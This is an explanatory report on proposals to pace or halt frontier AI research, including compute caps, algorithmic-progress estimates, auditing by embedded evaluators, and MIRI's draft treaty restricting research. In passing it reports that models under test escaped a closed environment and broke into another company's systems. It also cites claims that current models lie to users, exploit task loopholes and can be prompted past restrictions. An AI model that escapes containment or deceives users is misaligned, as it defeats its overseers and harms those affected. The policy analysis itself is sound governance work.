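# Defining and enforcing a slowdown of AI research when progress is incremental and dual-use

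## What a rule to slow AI research has to specify

A pacing rule is any binding or agreed rule that limits how fast the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) advance. The strictest form, a pause or halt, stops the work outright. Suppose a government has ordered a pause, and a company's engineers then find a method that trains a model of the same quality with 10% less computing. They have not built a more powerful model, but the method would lower the cost of a customer-service chatbot, the company's safety experiments, an air force's targeting system, and a successor to the best existing model. A regulator has to decide whether work on the method must stop, which an order to "pause" does not specify.

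### Inputs and stages

Developers make models more capable through compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the calculation that chips do, and a model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithms are the methods, such as the model's design and the procedure that adjusts it during training. Data is the text, code, images and records of solved tasks that the model learns from.

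Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. With the 10% method, a training run that used to take 10^26 FLOP takes 9 × 10^25, and a company that still uses 10^26 gets a model that would previously have needed about 1.11 × 10^26 (since 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). If the pause caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, the method is legal, and the best model anyone may build under the cap becomes slightly better.

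A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Pre-training is the first large training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) calls it the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Post-training is the later training that shapes and improves the model. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a customer or write a program. If one stage is stopped, the others can continue. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put off pre-training its next flagship model in November 2026, its smaller-scale research went on.

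The stages also feed into each other, so even a rule about inference needs a clause about data. A running model can write practice material or attempt graded tasks, and engineers can train its successor on the results. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, drafted rules for American companies in *How to pace the US frontier*. One would make them spend most of their compute on inference for paying customers. A company could then have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and send it back, or it could train on the logs of its customers' sessions. The group would have companies agree to do neither.

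Work is dual-use if people can use it for both an accepted purpose and a harmful or military one. A cheaper training method is almost always dual-use, because it works regardless of what the model is for. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, while safety research aims to make them understood, controllable and unlikely to cause harm. The two are similarly hard to separate, since work such as the 10% method serves both.

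### Pause, halt and pacing

A pause is a temporary stop to specified AI work, while a halt lasts until stated conditions hold, possibly for decades. Two people who both support "pacing" can disagree about whether any work should stop, because the term has a wider and a narrower sense. The AI Futures Project uses it for any measure that moderates when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction, which makes a pause the crudest form of pacing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, contrasts pacing with stopping. Under the pacing he describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), training and technical progress continue, but companies take adequate time to align their models (to make them pursue what their developers intend) and to safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping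 or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

Stops also differ in what begins and ends them. An unconditional temporary pause is easy to write down because it runs for a fixed time, but it expires whether or not the danger has passed. A conditional pause begins when a model crosses some threshold, such as passing most of a set of tests for copying itself to other computers, and ends when the developer has given enough evidence that the harm will not follow. It needs tests that people trust both for starting the pause and for ending it. A permanent ban needs no test for release, but algorithmic progress can weaken it. If methods keep improving, a dangerous model requires less and less compute, so a fixed cap on training runs protects less every year. To keep the ban effective, the regulator must either keep lowering the cap or restrict the research itself, which would include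 stopping the 10% method.

### The parts of a rule

The AI Futures Project sorts proposals by their target, the incentive they apply, the authority behind them, the auditor, and the auditor's access. A regulator would also need to know the rule's exemptions and its start and end dates, which the group discusses but doesn't use as headings in its classification.

The target is whatever the rule measures or controls. It may be:

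- the measured capability of frontier models
- the way a company divides its compute between uses
- the supply of compute as a whole
- the results of risk assessments
- the use of AI systems to automate AI research and development (R&D)
- the human researchers
- the public release of models
- the incentive to do research at all, which a government could weaken by making companies publish everything they find

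What the regulator has to decide about the 10% method depends largely on what the rule targets. One option is a rule on how companies divide their compute. The group suggests that they use at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves up to 5% for capabilities. Engineers may use that 5% to look for the 10% method, and nobody has to classify what they find, although the method would then let them get more out of the same 5%. Another of the group's proposals would let companies use a model for AI R&D only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The regulator would then need to know which model, if any, helped to find the method. A rule on measured capability, perhaps using the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests), would not be triggered until somebody trained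 a better model. Only a rule on risk requires anyone to judge the method by what it is likely to lead to, and that judgement is the hardest to make and to defend.

The rule must then set a limit, which can be a percentage, as with the shares of compute, or an absolute number, such as a ceiling in FLOP. It can also be a tax or subsidy, which makes the work more expensive or cheaper without forbidding it, or a flat requirement, such as that companies publish all their research. As an example of a limit on risk, the group suggests that a company must incur less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. It calls that figure enormously high and compares it with the Federal Aviation Administration's bound of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A risk limit is less exact than a FLOP ceiling, though both are numbers, because it relies on estimates by assessors who have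 no past catastrophes to count.

Dual-use work does the most damage to a rule through its exemptions. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its limits on automated R&D, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complex or too easy to abuse. It expects regulators to find it very hard to define safety research, partly because companies know more than regulators do and partly because most research will mix safety and capabilities work. It therefore proposes that companies publish, by default, the code and results of everything they run on their safety compute. A company would then pay the full cost of any capabilities work done there, while all its rivals would share the benefit. Code that would reveal a model's architecture could stay private. Publication removes a motive for cheating, but capabilities could still advance, because if a safety team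 found the 10% method, the whole industry would have it.

The auditor could be an independent body, a government agency, people from rival companies, the public, or whistleblowers, and AI systems could help with the work. How much the auditor sees matters as much as who it is. An auditor with little access would see only published documents and answers to a list of high-level questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected such answers from several companies for its Frontier Risk Report. An auditor with more access might have a company laptop with an employee's permissions, a place inside the company, or devices on the data centre's network that measure compute use directly. Amodei's plan relies on embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access; ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes them as having offices, access badges and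 company laptops. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps. An auditor who sees only test scores would learn of the 10% method after the next model was finished, while one who can read the company's code might learn of it the same week.

A rule also needs someone who can enforce it. The AI Futures Project assumes the US federal government does so, but thinks agreement among companies or action by a state government might be enough for some of its proposals. An agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress. Agreements among companies are limited by competition law, which restricts what rivals may settle between them. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will require government support. By November lawyers were publishing advice on the subject, including *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust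 Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up using AI. Its members' median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting aggressive pacing now would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or weakly good. All of them favour an immediate trial of moderate pacing so that institutions learn how to do it.

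When the rule should end depends on which other countries have agreed to it. The group puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, and estimates that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress draws on American models and methods. A purely American rule could therefore last about a year before the United States lost its lead. An international rule could last for years and perhaps decades, but it would need provisions for an overhang, the unused chips or methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends.

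### Why the question became practical in 2026

People have proposed pausing AI since at least 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the risks of strong ones. By the summer of 2026, two things had changed. AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, called recursive self-improvement. And in July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

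On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that they did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes much of the letter's reach to this restraint and to the word "pacing" rather than "pause" or "shutdown". He reported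 1,224 signatures on 29 July 2026.

Amodei signed the letter, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* also lists signatories from Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines. A tally that Mowshowitz reprints, with staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the share of employees who signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panic. Outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)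 complained that the text played down the chance of human extinction.

Company heads soon said more than the letter had. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that on the day the letter was published, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Amodei was more definite on 12 September: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed starting with embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then setting common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed that progress at the frontier needed pacing and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who heads the company that makes the Grok models, replied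 "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto.

They may have agreed on little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. His version applies to the release of models, while Amodei's applies to their improvement. Under Musk's version, a company could use the 10% method freely and train any model with it, as long as it didn't release the result.

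By the end of 2026 the main positions were these:

- Researchers at MIRI want an international halt that caps the size of training runs and restricts the research that would get around the cap.
- Amodei and the AI Futures Project would let development go on, but limit how fast companies, and the AI systems at work inside them, improve their models.
- Others would make each further step conditional on tests or proof of safeguards, an approach that OpenAI took up on 30 November, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).
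- Many who signed the July letter want governments to build the tools for a slowdown now and to decide later whether to use them.
- Opponents reject an imposed slowdown altogether, among them President Donald Trump, whose answer to Amodei, as Alberto quotes it, was that "whoever wins AI wins".

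## How AI progress adds up from small steps

If researchers found ten or eleven methods in a single year that each cut compute by 10%, and used them together, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a third. By the best-known estimate, methods improved at roughly that pace between 2012 and 2023. None of these methods would look like a breakthrough, so a rule aimed at breakthroughs wouldn't cover any of them. Researchers disagree about whether progress comes this way or mostly through a few large discoveries, and the answer affects what kind of rule could work.

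### Estimates of the yearly pace

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to 230 language models and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell by about 3x a year, halving roughly every eight months. A later recalculation with updated data gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 64x. The statistical model assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given date. Ho calls this clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where he reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. However, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two separate estimates that are close to 3x, one of them Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4x a year.

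*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure based on newer models, estimating that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by about 6x a year. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, usually become too easy within a year or two, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It defines a model's capability as C = k log F + b, where F is the training compute, k is how much capability a developer gains by adding compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from comparing larger and smaller models that Meta trained with the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama series. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) gives the 6x. Much of the uncertainty comes from k. Taken separately, the three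 Llama generations give 4x, 5x and 20x, and the full range runs from 1x to 50x.

Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates it at 16x to 60x a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, drew a line through the models that set each new low in the compute used to reach it. The median rate across these lines is 16x a year, and an average using his own weights is 60x. The individual lines range from about 2x to 30,000x, and his overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

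Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation) and already know the goal is reachable. In the comments under the full text of the post, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and that newer models shift some of their cost from training to inference. The critic still thought 3x was too low for catch-up, and their forecast implied a fall of about 13x over the following year.

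Ho's own best guess, covering post-training as well, is about 10x a year. Because gains multiply, even rates like these can consist of very small steps. A 3x year equals twelve monthly gains of about 10% (3^(1/12) ≈ 1.096) or 52 weekly gains of about 2% (3^(1/52) ≈ 1.021). The same calculation for the other estimates gives:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Stated range | Equal monthly gains | Equal weekly gains |
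|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | 10% | 2% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1x to 50x | 16% | 4% |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10x | 2x to 50x | 21% | 5% |
| MIRI (catch-up only) | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x | 26% to 41% | 5% to 8% |

### A documented chain of small gains

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to METR (2026), 36 people submitted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. A new record came about every nine days and increased speed by about 4.6% on average. Together, the records made training 31 times faster, which is a speed-up of more than 6x per year.

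The steps varied in size. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten records, which cut training time from 45 minutes to 7.8. The first change, to the learning rate and the way the model represents word order, saved almost 14 minutes. Muon, a new procedure for adjusting the model during training, saved another six and a half, and upgrading standard software saved about one. The nearly seventy later records made training another 5.5 times faster, at an average of about 2.5% each. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that contestants had published many of the latest improvements only in the contest's shared code.

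A gain in a hobby contest can spread to much larger models. *Aster* (2026) points out that developers used Muon to train Kimi K2, a large Chinese model. The contest's speed-up also seems to be mostly algorithmic progress in the strict sense, since *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the record holders' FLOP use fell about as fast as their times. But those estimates came from AI tools, and METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion.

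### Evidence for a few large steps

The contest keeps the model small, so it can't reveal a method that helps only large ones. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, may be the most important example. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates its gain in compute efficiency at about 7x. On a logarithmic scale, that is around 20% of all the gains over nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

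Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the transformer far more weight. They first trained small models with and without particular improvements, most of which raised efficiency by less than 2x. All the tested changes together made training 7.9x more efficient than with an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x. Small gains evidently overlap, so multiplying gains from separate reports will overestimate the total.

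The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at a low level of performance to 29x at a higher one, and they extrapolate that it reached 352x at the compute budgets of 2023. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, also helped more at large scale and contributes 3.7x. All the changes whose benefit does not depend on scale together contribute only 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

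This is a long extrapolation. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the conclusion is about compute budgets more than 100,000 times larger. The total would also have to be 6.5 times larger to match the 22,000x that the 2024 estimate implies for the same period. Many small changes or better data could explain that gap.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of data directly by combining a published training method from each year from 2019 to 2025 with a public text collection from each year. Better data multiplied efficiency by 12 and better methods by 3.7. Together they raised efficiency 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44x, so these gains seem to overlap as well. Much of the data work was filtering, for example with a program that predicts which web pages will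 improve a model. The experiments stopped at 10^19 FLOP, and Patel and Han think filtering may matter less for large models. They also think better methods were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a measure of efficiency would miss.

### The compute needed to find an innovation

An innovation can have a large effect even if it took little compute to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible on hardware as powerful as eight H100 chips, the size of the machine in the NanoGPT contest. A similar share would have been possible with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2.

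The two scale-dependent innovations on Barnett's list needed very different amounts of compute. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at full speed could do in about eleven hours. The Chinchilla experiments took about 10^23 FLOP, some 2,600 times as much. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5x a year and the hardware used about 2.1x a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s.

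Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, most later tests at large scale, post-training, and anything that closed companies didn't publish. These omissions make innovation seem to have needed less compute than it did, although researchers might have managed with less if they had had fewer chips. The catalogue also counts each innovation once, whether it saved 1% or 90%, so "half of the innovations" could account for far more or far less than half of the progress.

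### What each picture means for a rule

Suppose a regulator had required approval for every change that cut NanoGPT training time by at least 10%. Seven of the first nine changes would have needed approval. Later changes averaged well below that threshold, but together they made training more than five times faster. Contestants could also have avoided review by splitting up larger changes, as one early record combined four separate adjustments. If frontier research works like this, a test applied to each project fails even when everyone reports honestly. Lowering the threshold to 1% would catch more changes, but it would also send a large share of ordinary engineering to the regulator, often before anyone knew how much training time it would save.

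A limit on the total avoids this problem. For example, the AI Futures Project's 5% limit on the share of compute used for capabilities work applies equally to a hundred small experiments and one large one. A rule could also track the combined effect of all the steps by measuring capability, but it would react late and sometimes wrongly. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that their capability scale could detect it within two to three months under realistic conditions. In simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

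A rule that limited the rate of algorithmic progress itself would have to name a reference method, because the measured rate depends on it. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of improved transformers trained with ever more compute. The models' efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

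If scale-dependent steps matter most, a regulator can monitor progress more easily, because developers need many chips to confirm that such a method works and many more to benefit from it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that, according to industry practitioners, many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress, while Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically.

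The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett measures the cost of finding an innovation and Gundlach and colleagues measure the benefit of using it. A cap on large training runs would not have stopped anyone from inventing the transformer, but it would have prevented developers from gaining most of its advantage. The cap would do much less to limit methods that help equally at every scale, and researchers could find many of those with eight chips, a number Scher considers effectively undetectable.

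### Automated research and the number of steps

Automating AI R&D could multiply the number of steps even if each stays small. If the gains did not overlap, twice as many steps of the same size would turn a 3x yearly gain into 9x, and three times as many would turn it into 27x.

The public examples so far are modest. *Aster* describes an AI system that cut the NanoGPT record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, a gain of 1.6%, after two other AI systems had gained 0.9% and 1.3%. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. This took about 14,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 chips, equal to some 40 chips running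 day and night. In both cases, the people who ran the systems reported the results themselves.

Much of the evidence from the largest companies is self-reported too. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites Anthropic's finding that its models significantly outperform people at speeding up AI training when both have the same amount of time. Anthropic also reported that its models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers. It is less clear that such work has accelerated AI as a whole. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its recent Mythos models set a new, higher trend, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up.

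Compute could also hold automated researchers back. If much of past progress came from scaling up two innovations, trying more ideas will not reproduce it without larger training runs. Ho now thinks this makes a runaway feedback loop less likely, though he does not rule it out. Automated researchers may find it easier to improve data. Patel and Han relay the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that they could find many improvements like those of the past simply by training on different data and comparing the results.

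### Data that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a company's own record of the changes it made to its training methods and data. For each change, the record would need to include the compute spent finding it (counting failed attempts), the compute spent confirming it, and the gain in a full-sized model. If most of the progress came from hundreds of changes found and confirmed on a few chips, a test for each project would be hopeless. If most of it came from a handful of changes that each needed a large run to confirm, controlling large runs would cover most of the important changes. Barnett suggests starting by estimating the gain from each innovation in his catalogue and asking researchers how much compute their unpublished experiments used.

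Ho suggests that researchers outside the companies could repeat the comparison of LSTMs and transformers with far more compute, and could study what happens to progress when a team has too little compute. Post-training is harder to study from outside because companies publish too little about how much compute they use on it for anyone to work out a reliable trend. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. The published estimates cannot show whether those gains came in small steps or large ones.

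## The case for a halt that caps training and restricts research

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Nobody could have applied this limit as written, because the letter did not define power and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so rivals had no figure to stay under. Developers also learn what a model can do only after training it, when they would already have broken the pause. The letter asked only for a stop to training, so engineers could have kept looking for the 10% method.

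Lawmakers have since set thresholds in FLOP, which a developer can estimate before a training run begins. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a California law of 2025 covers frontier models above 10^26. Developers that cross either threshold take on duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but may still train and sell the model.

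*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would use a FLOP threshold to stop the work altogether. The paper, from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, contains a full draft treaty with notes on each article.

### Why MIRI's team wants a halt

The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The team's main worry is that developers could not control such a system, and people might get no second attempt if it went wrong. An automated process shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can read a goal off those numbers or write one into them. Developers already struggle with problems the team considers much easier. Despite their efforts, current models lie to users, exploit loopholes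 in their tasks and can be led past their restrictions by carefully worded prompts.

The argument doesn't require catastrophe to be likely. The team reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and it points out that governments already guard against dangers hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. These estimates are opinions about an event without precedent, so they are less reliable than a measured failure rate. But an opponent who accepts the team's reasoning about risk has to defend a much lower estimate with no better data.

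Some companies hope that AI systems will do much of the safety research themselves, in which case a short pause might be enough. The team doubts this, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and more capable ones may be too dangerous to rely on. It also doesn't think one country can stop alone. An American halt might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese halt might last a couple of years before somebody else did. The team therefore wants those two countries to lead a global agreement that could last for decades, though it accepts that no government is ready to sign one.

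### The limits in numbers

An international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the agreement under an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China. The main limits are these:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
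| Post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Linked chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or memory | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Before a training run in the monitored band, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, and both must approve in writing. The Technical Body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

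The ban would keep new training below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by the team's count 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. The team doesn't think a treaty could prevent that, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. It does think a treaty could prevent large modifications, which is why the proposal limits post-training separately.

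The chip limit is designed to fit the FLOP limits. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so sixteen of them running at half that speed do about 1.6 × 10^16. An undeclared but legal cluster of that size would reach the monitored band, at 10^22 FLOP, in 7.3 days, but would need two years of uninterrupted running to reach the ban at 10^24. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the ban in less than three hours, which is why the draft puts large data centres under continuous inspection.

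Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the rule by accident. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. The team expects inspectors to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, is unsure about 1,000, and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100, a range that includes its own limit of 16.

### How better methods wear the limits down

Suppose a capability costs 10^24 FLOP today, and methods improve by a factor g each year. The cost falls to 10^22, the bottom of the monitored band, after ln 100 / ln g years:

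| Yearly gain in methods | Years from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 |
| 6x | 2.6 |
| 20x | 1.5 |
| 60x | 1.1 |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses the full range of rates, from 3x to 60x. The higher rates are for catch-up progress and are arguably the relevant ones for a developer trying to keep its training under the cap.

Progress weakens the chip limit in the same way. At 3x a year, a model that takes sixteen H100s two years to train would take them eight months after one year, less than three months after two years, and about a week after 4.2 years. To keep the protection constant, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it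 would be wrong to try.

The team set its ban below the level at which it expected danger, to leave a buffer. If a dangerous model needed 10^27 FLOP, the buffer would last 6.3 years with training efficiency improving 3x a year, and 3.9 years at 6x. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and the buffer shrinks before the treaty begins. At 3x a year, a developer using 10^24 FLOP in the autumn of 2026 could achieve roughly what took 4 × 10^24 when the team chose its limits.

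All these figures assume that methods would keep improving at the old pace during a halt. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains depend on scale, a cap on training alone would slow the erosion but not stop it. Nine of the 36 innovations Barnett catalogued needed almost no computing to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. He adds that scarcity would push researchers towards methods that need few chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that researchers could keep improving models even if the world's supply of compute froze, and without crossing the thresholds that trigger regulation.

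A cap alone might therefore be enough for a treaty that only needs to hold for a year or two, but not for one that has to hold for decades. Even if the cap cut progress from 3x a year to 1.7x, about half the pace on a logarithmic scale, the compute needed to train a given capability would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over eight years. Finke (2026) agrees in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such a cap will not pause AI development by itself.

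This steady erosion leads MIRI's team to propose restricting research, which it calls "controversial and normally a bad idea". The team also fears a sudden jump. Governments could see gradual progress coming and adjust the limits, but an advance as large as the transformer could remove two years' worth of protection with little warning. The team also worries about approaches to AI that need few chips, because limits on training compute would not protect against them.

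Scher guesses that criminalizing the restricted research would cut the effort that goes into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress also fell to 10% of its former pace, a 3x yearly gain would become about 12%, and going from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take some 42 years instead of four. That is probably too hopeful, because the remaining researchers would drop their weakest ideas first. It also assumes that people, rather than AI systems, do the research. But it shows why the team considers the restriction worthwhile despite its drawbacks, since it could extend a halt from a few years to a few decades.

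### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII opens with a limit on its own reach. It applies only to research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification of the treaty. Within that limit it names four kinds of restricted research:

- improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed
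- ways of spreading training over many sites that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the FLOP limits
- advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The clause on training methods would cover a wide range of work. Elsewhere the draft counts selecting and generating data among the methods used to create frontier models, so the clause could apply to a program that picks better web pages for training. If better data accounts for as much of past progress as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, a rule that left out data work would miss a large part of the problem.

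Developers could get around the chip limit by spreading a training run across many clusters. If they could link a hundred legal clusters of sixteen H100s without losing efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week, instead of the two years a single cluster would need. The draft forbids such linking, but inspectors would have trouble detecting it, so the team wants to stop the research before the technique works well. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing this research.

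The clauses on chips do not include the words "significantly" or "dramatically", perhaps because a small gain in hardware is easier to measure than a small gain in methods. The team is particularly concerned that efficient chips make a secret data centre harder to find because they use less electricity.

The next paragraph of the article permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. This is the team's main answer to the objection that a halt would prevent useful research. The team expects the restriction to do negligible damage outside AI, but concedes that it may have to be fairly broad within the field. Existing models would also remain available to doctors, scientists and businesses.

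That answer works better for products than for methods. Suppose a hospital's engineers build a model that reads X-rays and, along the way, find the 10% method. Their model is legal, but the method would work for any model. The draft treaty covers such accidents by requiring each country to set up secure channels for reporting and containing them. The hospital could keep its X-ray reader, but everyone else would lose the benefit of the discovery. The world would also lose whatever a more capable general model might have contributed to medicine, and the team admits that its treaty gives up such benefits. Article VIII has no exemption for safety researchers. The exceptions for safety evaluations apply only to the limits on the size of training runs, so safety research that improves training methods would have to pass the same test as any other research.

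Article VIII divides restricted research into controlled research, which governments must monitor and open to review, and prohibited research, which they must prevent. The text would leave a Research Controls division within the Technical Body to decide which work belongs in which category. Countries must not assist prohibited research in any way, including by funding, hosting, supervising, publishing or teaching it. The list of forbidden assistance is long so that nobody can evade the ban by splitting a project between countries, as when a company in one country employs a researcher in another who operates chips in a third.

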